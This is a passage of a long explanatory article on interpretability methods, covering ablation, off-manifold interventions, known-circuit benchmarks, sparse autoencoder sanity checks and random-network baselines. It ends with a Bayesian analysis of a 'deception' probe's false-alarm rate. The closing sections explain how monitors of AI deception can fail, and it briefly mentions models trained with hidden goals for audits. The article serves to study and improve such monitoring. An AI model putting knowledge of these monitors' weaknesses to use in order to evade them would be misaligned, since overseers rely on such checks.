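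Freezing the outputs of five known induction heads at their average values removed 60.8 percent of the gain. Wang had also grouped the model's 144 heads by how well the directions one head writes to match those another reads from. One group of 30 heads included all five induction heads, and freezing it removed 94.7 percent of the gain. Freezing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of only 1.9 percent, so the number of heads frozen does not explain the result.

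According to Wang, the other 25 heads have almost no effect individually, which is consistent with redundancy. The experiment doesn't show whether they contribute all the time or only after the main heads are ablated. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier evidence of the second possibility, where normally dormant components became active after an ablation. Recording the remaining heads before and after the ablation would help to distinguish these possibilities.

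### High variance and importance

Redundancy also affects the ablation of directions, since many heads can read the same direction in the residual stream. Later components may not use the directions that PCA ranks first. For example, if a network's output depends only on the second of two units, the first could account for 99 percent of the variance and still have no effect on the output.

Wang's reader-writer PCA instead looks for directions that the model's weights use heavily. It adds up the contributions of the matrices through which attention heads, input embeddings and the output layer read from or write to the residual stream:

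S = Σ XXᵀ / tr(XXᵀ)

X is one such matrix, and dividing by the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, gives each matrix equal weight. The leading eigenvectors of S are the directions that these matrices share most. From the first ten, Wang chose the two most closely tied to a token's position compared with its identity, because induction depends on position. For GPT-2, this choice needs only the weights. The Pythia models have no matrix of position vectors, so Wang estimated one from activations.

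Wang then deleted the two directions from the residual stream before every layer and before the output. If V is a matrix with the two directions as columns, each state x becomes x − VVᵀx. For this deletion and three others, the table gives the share of the induction gain removed, followed by the increase in loss on ordinary text. The other three delete the top two components of ordinary PCA, the two units with the largest activations, and the top two components of the position vectors.

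| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | Pythia-160m | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader-writer PCA | 92.3% / 1.6 | 82.5% / 3.4 | 81.8% / 1.3 | 95.8% / 8.1 | 85.9% / 9.7 | 89.5% / 8.6 |
| Activation PCA | 87.4% / 7.0 | 88.5% / 7.7 | 86.6% / 3.4 | 42.0% / 3.8 | 78.0% / 7.2 | 84.5% / 8.2 |
| Largest units | 57.5% / 4.2 | 71.2% / 5.1 | −19.0% / 1.8 | 35.4% / 2.4 | 83.5% / 6.9 | 36.5% / 8.4 |
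| Positional PCA | 31.3% / 0.4 | 2.3% / 0.1 | 2.0% / 0.0 | 32.1% / 4.2 | 87.9% / 6.5 | 68.1% / 9.3 |

The last row gives the clearest evidence that high variance need not mean importance. In GPT-2 medium and large, the position vectors vary most along two directions that matter little for induction. In GPT-2 large, deleting the two most active units even increased the induction gain, although it made the model worse at ordinary text.

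The comparison with activation PCA, which deletes the high-variance directions, is less one-sided. Activation PCA removed more of the gain in GPT-2 medium and large, and reader-writer PCA had a big advantage only in Pythia-160m. In the GPT-2 models, the main strength of reader-writer PCA is that it did less damage elsewhere. The loss is measured in nats, so an increase of 1.6 divides the typical probability of the correct next token by about 5, while an increase of 7.0 divides it by about 1,100. In the Pythia models, reader-writer PCA raised the loss by 8.1 to 9.7 nats. A model that damaged can hardly predict text at all, so its failure to copy is weak evidence about copying in particular.

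### States the model never reaches

A model may also fail after an intervention because the intervention put it in a state that no input produces. Steering off a curved manifold is one example. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem is more general. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre.

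In real models, three common methods also produced states that differed from natural ones by more than natural variation would explain. The methods were adding the difference between two class means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find directions that, when patched, change the output in the intended way.

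Some of these differences are harmless, because later layers ignore them. Others activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has four inputs and three hidden units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if its units sum to more than zero. Each class has two natural states, and the difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

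| State | Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, plus difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, second, plus difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the difference changes both B states to class A, but the first changes only because of unit 3, which is never active for a natural state. The result shows that the vector can control the network, but gives little evidence about how the network normally recognises class A.

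Grant and colleagues suggest moving an altered state to the nearest mixture of natural class-A states. In this example, the move undoes the change of class, and they take this to confirm that the original effect was unnatural. However, the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states, and the network doesn't assign that to class A either. An average of natural states can itself be unnatural, just as the midpoint between two days on the weekday circle lies off the circle.

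Hidden effects may also appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context signal of 0.9 is too weak to push any natural state into a third class, C, but it is strong enough after the intervention on the first B state. A researcher who tested the intervention without that signal would miss the effect.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that keeps altered states close to the average of natural states with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence from natural states without lowering accuracy. They warn that reducing divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

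### Patching through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues had already described a case in which patching a direction succeeds through a normally inactive pathway. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2. Unit 1 has no effect on the output, and unit 2 is always zero, so the signal passes through unit 3.

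Suppose a researcher runs the network on an input of 1 and patches in activity from a run on 5. Patching unit 3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) instead replaces the sum of units 1 and 2, which is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second. This adds 2 to each of those units, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. The sum differed between the runs only because of unit 1, which doesn't affect the output, but the patch also changed unit 2, which does.

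Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences with the correct name. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone, the correct name is "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to carry the order of the names. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent, whereas patching the whole layer increased it by 8 percent. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction fell from 46.7 to 13.5 percent. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, with the reduction falling from 140.7 to 127.5 percent.

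In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, objected that the check can also reject correct directions. They applied the check to unit 3 of the copying network. Removing the ineffective part left the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

That figure depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the standard patching formula requires, gives the full output of 5. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) then also gives 5, because removing its ineffective part leaves the same direction. The check therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in a network with only one output. This problem doesn't carry over directly to GPT-2 small, whose feed-forward layer writes to 768 dimensions.

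Wu and colleagues also pointed out that patching the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. They consider this a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the change in preference is a better measure, because several components contribute to the answer and three effects of this size together would reverse that answer.

The deeper disagreement is over whether to call the pathway an "illusion". Patching the whole layer might have no effect because the layer contains two real signals that cancel, in which case patching one of them reveals something about the model. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs. Wu and colleagues regard the effect as an ordinary fact about distributed representations and reject the term.

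Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often patching would use a hidden pathway if one existed. They planted pathways that were inactive on every test prompt in four models with up to 7 billion parameters, then switched the pathways off to see which interventions depended on them. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", and the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes relied mostly on the pathways. When the task was subject–verb agreement, the share in GPT-2 small was at most 7 percent, probably because the model's own signal was stronger. Gradient descent will therefore use a hidden pathway when that is easier than using the normal mechanism.

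Measuring how far an altered state was from natural ones did not expose these cases. On the pronoun task, successes through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes. Liu and Chen had better results with a test of later layers. They limited each neuron to the range it has when the model normally gives the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but was unreliable when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural.

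In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successes with standard interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. This supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about how common the problem is, but only for pathways that involve such neurons. In the models with planted pathways, the same measure detected 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes that involved out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6 percent of those in which the neurons stayed in range.

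When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the main directions that carried the answer, the unmodified models produced some suspicious cases. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of the successes on subject–verb agreement depended on out-of-range neurons. Nobody can confirm the mechanism in these models, because they have no planted pathway to switch off.

Liu and Chen also tried penalising unnatural activity in later layers while DAS searched for a direction. In GPT-2 small, on the pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of successes that came through out-of-range pathways from nearly all to under 5 percent, and lowered the success rate from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. When they prevented DAS from using the genuine signal, the penalty made successes less common, but at least 92 percent of the remaining successes still came through the planted pathways.

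## Testing the methods on systems that are already understood

Liu and Chen could tell when an intervention had used the wrong pathway because they had planted that pathway themselves. Researchers can test a method of analysis in the same way, by applying it to a system they understand and comparing the result with what they know. Neuroscientists have done this with a computer chip. Interpretability researchers use transformers built to run a known program and networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

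### A chip running three video games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502 processor as if it were a brain. The chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Other researchers had mapped its connections from microscope photographs, so a simulation could reproduce the state of its roughly 3,500 transistors. Jonas and Kording simulated the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour.

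Engineers can explain the chip completely. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on or off. One instruction might add the numbers in two registers, which each store one byte. Adders do the addition. They are built from logic gates, and each gate is built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard analyses would lead a neuroscientist to this explanation.

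They first used an algorithm designed to find cell types in brain tissue to sort the transistors around three registers by their connections. It found one group that stored information, two that mostly turned a 1 into a 0 or the reverse, and another that controlled the registers' access to a shared data line. These roles are real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

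For the lesion study, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Lesioning had no effect for 1,565 of the transistors, while lesioning any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. A neuroscientist might be tempted to conclude that some of the last group are specialized for Donkey Kong.

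A simple adder shows why that would be a mistake. Suppose a transistor helps produce the carry when the chip adds two binary digits. The carry should be 1 only for 1 + 1, so if the lesion fixes the carry at 0, the adder still gives the right answer for 0 + 0, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0. If Donkey Kong is the only game that adds 1 and 1 in that position before its first frame, only Donkey Kong fails. But the transistor has the same function in all three games, and Space Invaders might need it a second later. The lesion shows which games depended on the transistor during the test, but not what the transistor computes.

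Jonas and Kording then counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared the transistors' firing rates with the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors had strong tuning curves, much like those of neurons. But none of the five they plotted is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the picture and the instructions the chip is running change between stages of the game.

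The activity also had statistical properties seen in brain recordings. Most pairs among 64 transistors were only weakly correlated, but treating the transistors as independent gave very poor predictions of how many would switch together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in neurons and often hope it will reveal how the neurons interact. Average activity in different regions of the chip also had rhythms, which engineers know are by-products of the computation.

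Granger causality produced some correct results and some wrong ones. The method infers that one signal influences another if the first signal's past improves predictions of the second beyond those made from the second's own past. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. A researcher without the wiring diagram would not know which results to trust.

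The last analysis was the closest to the population methods described above. Jonas and Kording used non-negative matrix factorisation, which resembles PCA but allows no negative values, to reduce the activity of all the transistors to six components. Two of these followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. The method had found variables that matter to the chip, but they felt that these variables offered little insight into how it processes information. They also had an advantage over neuroscientists, because they could compare the six components with 25 known signals and pick the clearest of the 150 possible matches.

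### Differences between chips and brains

One objection is that chips, unlike brains, are designed. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, argues that engineers keep the levels of a computer separate. Game programmers don't need to know how the transistors work, and hardware engineers don't need to know about the games, so there is little reason for a transistor to correspond to anything on the screen. In a brain or a neural network, learning gradually adjusts the parts to improve the performance of the whole, which may explain why some parts track things in the outside world. The essay's example is "Jennifer Aniston neurons", which respond to a particular person.

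This is a good reason to expect tuning to be more informative in a trained system than in a chip. But tuning can still mislead. Grace Lindsay and her colleagues found that the object-selective neurons in the image network made no difference to its overall ability to recognise things.

Another objection is that transistors lack the redundancy of neurons. Almost half of the chip's transistors were individually essential to all three games, whereas a mammal can usually lose a neuron without any visible effect. Jonas and Kording point out that removing a single neuron can have a marked effect in a small animal such as the worm *C. elegans*. Redundancy also makes some methods less reliable, so a chip without backup parts is an easier test in this respect. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses a finding that Granger causality fails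 because of the same mechanisms that keep a neural circuit working when its properties change.

The objection that the experiments were crude is harder to answer. Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game, with no player, and they used whole games instead of tasks that isolate one computation. They acknowledge that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. A better experiment might have used short programs that varied the operation and the numbers independently, like the crossed conditions dPCA requires. Jonas and Kording also didn't try dPCA, jPCA or LFADS, so their results are not direct evidence against those methods.

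The study does show that a researcher can find smooth tuning curves, lesions with specific effects and components that match real variables without getting much closer to understanding a system's mechanism. More data would not necessarily have helped, since Jonas and Kording could already record every transistor without noise. Interpretability researchers can likewise record every activation in a language model without noise.

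### Standards of understanding

Jonas and Kording discuss several standards for understanding a system. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik proposed that people understand a radio when they can repair a broken one. By a similar standard, people would understand a brain area if they could replace it with an artificial part that does the same job. David Marr and Tomaso Poggio distinguished three levels of explanation: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. Engineers can explain the 6502 at all three levels.

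The essay on language models also distinguishes three senses of understanding. The author thinks neuroscientists can understand a language model in the sense of finding internal variables that track the environment or behaviour, and is even more confident that they can sometimes find reliable ways to change behaviour through those variables. The author's answer is "surely not" if understanding requires a full mechanistic account, as precise as our account of how turning a key starts an engine. The author gives the same answers for brains.

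The first of these standards is fairly low. The analysis of the chip partly met it by finding the clock and the read–write signal, but Jonas and Kording still didn't consider the chip understood. The essay's case for optimism also relies on the many interpretable features researchers have extracted from language models, so it matters whether a feature that looks interpretable reflects something the model has learned.

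### Transformers with known circuits

A language-model version of the chip experiment needs a transformer whose workings are known in advance. Researchers can write a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and compile it into weights with Tracr. One such program calculates, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the sequence x, a, x, b, the answers are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. The correct circuit consists of a feed-forward step in the first layer, which marks each "x", and an attention head in the second layer, which averages the marks.

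Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so a method that works on compiled weights could fail on an ordinary model. *InterpBench* (2024) addresses this by training a new transformer to follow the compiled one. The training requires that swapping a component's activity between two inputs change the answer in the same way as swapping the corresponding variable in the program, and it penalizes contributions from other components. The benchmark contains 86 models with known circuits. In its first comparison, ACDC found the circuits much better than subnetwork probing. ACDC removes connections that make little difference when patched, while subnetwork probing learns which parts to keep. ACDC and a gradient-based method were statistically indistinguishable.

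Recent methods do well on a harder selection of these models. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the circuits of some models and had it find the circuits of others. They scored the network by the probability that it ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside the circuit, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Median score on 16 unseen circuits |
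|---|---|
| PGExplainer, fitted separately to each model | 0.950 |
| Graph network trained on other models' circuits | 0.946 |
| The same network without exchange of information between connections | 0.926 |

These differences are small given that there were only 16 cases, and the middle half of the graph network's scores ranged from 0.841 to 0.980. A method can also score high while making many errors, because most connections lie outside the circuit. If 20 of a model's 250 connections belong to the circuit, a score of 0.946 means that, on average, about 12 connections outside the circuit rank above each one inside it.

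Models with known answers are also harder to produce than you might expect from the size of the benchmark. Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 models, but 21 did not reproduce the behaviour of their programs after training, and one program took too long to compile. They also excluded 48 of the original models because these had the same circuits as eight others, so the benchmark contains far fewer independent tests than models.

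Finding a circuit is only part of an explanation. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the correct circuits of 84 InterpBench models and asked them to explain the 163 components. The agents recorded activations, proposed a function for each component and tested it with interventions. They then assigned each component to one of five categories, described its function and inferred the model's overall task.

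| Agent's underlying model | Correct category | Quality of description | Correct task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The category scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that always chose the most common category would score 0.44. The descriptions are a better measure of whether the agents understood the components, and even the best two agents scored below 0.6 on those. The task scores are also hard to interpret, because the agents received examples of the models' inputs and outputs and might have guessed the task from those alone. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger agents usually based their first hypotheses on what they had observed, and more often went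 wrong when testing them.

Each of these models runs one small algorithm, so methods that succeed on them may not work on a model that handles ordinary language. Researchers have also trained larger models to have a hidden goal, which gives an alignment audit a known answer. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) compromises between realism and control by training a five-layer model on children's stories and allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer to be active at a time. Each feed-forward layer's output is then a sum of eight known vectors, the kind of structure that SAEs and transcoders are supposed to find.

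The neurons were also easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model. A language model wrote descriptions of neurons and used each description to predict which texts would activate that neuron. Its accuracy was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well, and 0.5 for chance. Small circuits were often enough to reproduce a prediction. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", eleven neurons were enough to retain 95 percent of the model's probability for "eat", and removing them reduced that probability to 20 percent of its original value.

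Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer and measured how closely each method recovered the layer's true vectors. The average cosine similarity between a true vector and its closest match was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The closest of 8,192 random directions in a space of this size would have a cosine similarity of about 0.24, so the SAE did better than chance but often missed the true direction by a wide margin. The test was easier than interpreting an ordinary language model, because the researchers gave both methods the correct number of vectors and the correct number active at once, which nobody knows for an ordinary model.

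Artificial data show even more clearly that an SAE can reconstruct its data well while recovering few of the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* built each example from about 20 of 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. One design, TopK, recovered 43 percent of the features, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while a closely related design, BatchTopK, recovered only three features. With so many directions in so few dimensions, different dictionaries can reconstruct the same data almost equally well.

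### Features in random networks

Random networks provide the opposite test, because a method should not find evidence of learning in a network that has learned nothing. Similarly, if the rotations recorded in the motor cortex are meaningful, matched random data should not rotate as strongly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

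They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its state before training, and with versions whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. They trained separate SAEs on each version and sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model described each feature based on the texts that activated it most, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other examples had activated it.

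Random and trained networks had similar scores in many settings. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector. In the random networks, many features responded to a single word, such as "papers", "small" or "tasks". Such features are easy to describe, but they don't show that the network has learned anything.

A random network can produce them because it preserves some of the structure of its input. Suppose that an input vector x is a sum of a few directions, which we can write as x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

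Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active. An SAE could therefore recover features of the text from the random network's activations. Real transformers also have nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random nonlinear networks could preserve this kind of structure and perhaps strengthen it.

The features are therefore not necessarily artifacts of the SAEs. Heap and colleagues conclude only that high average scores don't show that an SAE has found learned computations. They could still distinguish the trained models from the random ones by measuring how widely a feature's activity was spread over different words, because this spread increased with depth only in the trained models. Some features in the trained models responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions, which suggests a more abstract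 meaning.

Other studies have found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In early work on a one-layer transformer, Anthropic reported that interpretability scores distinguished trained from random weights, and another group found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random networks among their smaller models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. They suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way that particular words are.

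*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reverses the experiment, using a trained language model and partly frozen SAEs, in which some parts were random. These SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones at probing. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. In one version, however, the SAE's directions could move up to 37 degrees from their random starting points, so some learning was possible.

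### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) relates such findings to a well-known demonstration from brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the photographs. The analysis tested thousands of small blocks of tissue individually, without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 blocks and a threshold of 0.001, for example, chance alone would produce about ten positive results.

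The paper reproduces this error with a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an early language model. Several principal components of its activity correlated with whether film reviews were positive or negative. The paper acknowledges that correcting for multiple tests would remove these correlations. Simple probes could also classify the reviews with better than chance accuracy, which is a more difficult problem because it was not a statistical accident.

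The comparison with the salmon is misleading here because the salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, while a random network receives the text and passes much of it on. Sentiment depends heavily on which words appear, as the success of classifiers that ignore word order shows. A probe can therefore decode sentiment from a random network, but this doesn't show that the network has learned to represent it.

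The paper therefore proposes comparing a trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. If a researcher analyses B random networks and b of them score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual 0.05 threshold. The method is therefore practical for simple analyses, but repeating a computationally demanding one 20 times may not be.

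Using 100 random networks for each of three probing tasks changed the conclusions considerably:

| What the probe predicted | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews, in BERT | Every layer was better than guessing | No layer was significantly better |
| Parts of speech, in BERT | Accuracy was highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers were significantly better |
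| Locations of places, in Pythia-160m | Even the input vectors were far better than guessing | The final layers were clearly better |

The sentiment result doesn't rule out an effect of training, since the trained network's advantage grew in later layers and a larger test might have detected it. For the locations, the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained input vectors. Those vectors alone predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45, so much of the apparent "world map" was present before the first layer. Randomising the input vectors as well would have tested whether any part of training contributed to the map. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests using partly trained networks, or randomising only some layers, to find where and when a representation develops.

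According to the paper, the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well. A comparison with random networks cannot solve this. The paper doesn't dispute that the network implements one algorithm, but points out that researchers still need evidence that favours one explanation over the others.

Redundant attention heads cause this problem too. If either of two heads is enough, then two different circuits, each containing only one of the heads, reproduce the behaviour perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because both are the same size. Random networks would fail at the task, so comparing against them would seem to confirm whichever circuit the researcher found. Removing each head separately, and then both together, would reveal the redundancy.

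## Reverse inference from activations to mental states

Neuroscientists use the term "reverse inference" for concluding that a mental process is present because an activity pattern linked to it has appeared. For example, a researcher might find that a direction in a language model's activations is usually active when the model deceives someone, and then conclude that the model is being deceptive whenever the direction is active. This conclusion can be wrong even if the link is real and the model uses the information the direction carries, because the same direction may also be active during other processes.

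### Language and Broca's area

Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained of an "epidemic" of reverse inference in brain imaging. In one of his examples, researchers found more activity in the striatum of rats when they nursed pups than when they received cocaine. Because this brain region is often active during reward, they concluded that nursing was more rewarding. That conclusion would follow only if nothing except reward activated the striatum.

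If other processes also activate an area, its activity is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence:

P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) / P(active)

P(active) = P(active | process) × P(process) + P(active | no process) × P(no process)

The vertical bar means "given", and P(process) is the prior, the probability of the process before anyone looks at the brain. The result depends on the prior and on the area's selectivity, which is how much more often the area is active when the process occurs than when it doesn't.

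Poldrack estimated the selectivity of Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe associated with language. He counted how many of the 3,222 experimental comparisons then in the BrainMap database, drawn from 749 papers, reported activity within a 20-millimetre cube.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 19.1 percent of the language comparisons and 8.5 percent of the others. The ratio of these two rates, called the Bayes factor, is 2.3, and by a common convention a value between 1 and 3 is weak evidence. Activity in the area would raise a 50 percent prior probability of language to 69 percent, and a 10 percent prior to only 20 percent. Inactivity is even weaker evidence, because the area was inactive in 81 percent of the language comparisons. It would lower a 50 percent prior to 47 percent.

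Smaller regions were more selective. The Bayes factor was 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube and 1.7 for a 40-millimetre one. A common definition of Broca's area is about the size of a 28-millimetre cube. Poldrack also warned that the database sorted experiments into broad categories such as "language" and "attention", which probably don't match the brain's own divisions.

Popular accounts can be much less careful. *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, Poldrack's lecture slides, quotes 2007 claims about American voters' feelings. According to one, pictures of the politician Fred Thompson increased activity in the inferior frontal cortex, "a brain structure associated with empathy". That region also contains Broca's area, so another writer could have taken similar activity as a sign of language processing.

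### Likelihoods, databases and decoders

*What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* defends reverse inference. It argues that activity in well-studied brain areas can serve as a marker of particular mental processes, because processing the sounds of words and processing their meanings consistently activate different parts of the prefrontal cortex.

A likelihood-based defence of reverse inference leaves out the prior. It compares how probable the activity is under two hypotheses, so even an unselective area can provide some evidence. For example, activity in Broca's area favours "language" over "no language" by 2.3 to 1, whatever the prior. Such a ratio is useful for comparing two theories of the same task, but it doesn't give the probability of either theory, and it may change completely if one of them is compared with a different rival. Henson (2006) recommends a complementary approach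 called forward inference, in which researchers look for an experiment where competing theories predict qualitatively different patterns of activity.

Large databases allow better estimates of an area's selectivity, but they can't make the area more selective. Poldrack's *Inferring mental states from imaging data* uses Neurosynth, which automatically collects results from published studies, to show that the anterior cingulate cortex is associated with errors, conflict, difficulty, pain and attention, among other things. A database is also a poor source of priors, because its proportions reflect what researchers chose to study. About 27 percent of the comparisons in BrainMap involved language, but we can't infer from this how likely a new experiment is to involve language.

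Multivariate decoding combines evidence from many areas. If two areas each had a Bayes factor of 2.3 and were otherwise independent, activity in both together would have a Bayes factor of about 5. Researchers train a classifier on the whole pattern and measure its accuracy on new people or tasks, which tests the reverse inference directly. But a classifier trained on eight tasks will choose one of the eight even when a person is doing a ninth. A probe on a language model is the same kind of decoder and has the same limitation.

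### A probe for deception

Suppose a probe labelled "deception" fires on 90 percent of deceptive replies and 1 percent of honest ones. Its Bayes factor is 90, far above the conventional threshold of 10 for strong evidence. But if 1 reply in 1,000 is deceptive, then in 100,000 replies the probe fires on 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only about 8 percent of the replies it flags (90 of 1,089) are deceptive.

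| Share of replies that are deceptive | Probability of deception when the probe fires |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 90.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

Test sets often contain equal numbers of deceptive and honest replies. If deception is much rarer in use, a probe that looks almost perfect in testing can still produce mostly false alarms. For example, if 1 in 1,000 replies is deceptive and the probe catches 90 percent of those, it can flag only about 0.09 percent of honest replies if half of its alarms are to be correct. Checking the probe at several tokens in the same reply may not help, because whatever caused the first false alarm may cause the others.

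One likely cause is that the probe detects the topic of lying instead of the act. It might then fire on a truthful summary of a fraud trial and miss a false answer about a train timetable. Suppose that 1 percent of honest replies discuss lying and the probe fires on 90 percent of those. These replies alone would account for 0.9 percentage points of its 1 percent false-alarm rate. If the probe also fires on 90 percent of the deceptive replies that discuss lying, it cannot separate honest from deceptive replies on that topic, even though overall it still fires on 90 percent of deceptive replies and 1 percent of honest ones. To detect this problem, a researcher needs to test the probe on both honest and deceptive replies about lying, and on both kinds of reply about other subjects.

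Labelling SAE features by the texts that activate them most strongly can hide poor selectivity too. Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 texts, of which 300 are about lying and the rest are about magic tricks, counterfeit goods and camouflage. If the texts about lying activate it most strongly, the top 20 may all be about lying, and "lying" will seem the obvious name, though it would be wrong for 70 percent of the texts that activate the feature. The top examples also can't show what share of texts about lying leave the feature inactive. A researcher can estimate both rates by sampling texts at every level of activity, including zero, and weighting each level by how common it is.

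### NeuroCogMap's cognitive atlas

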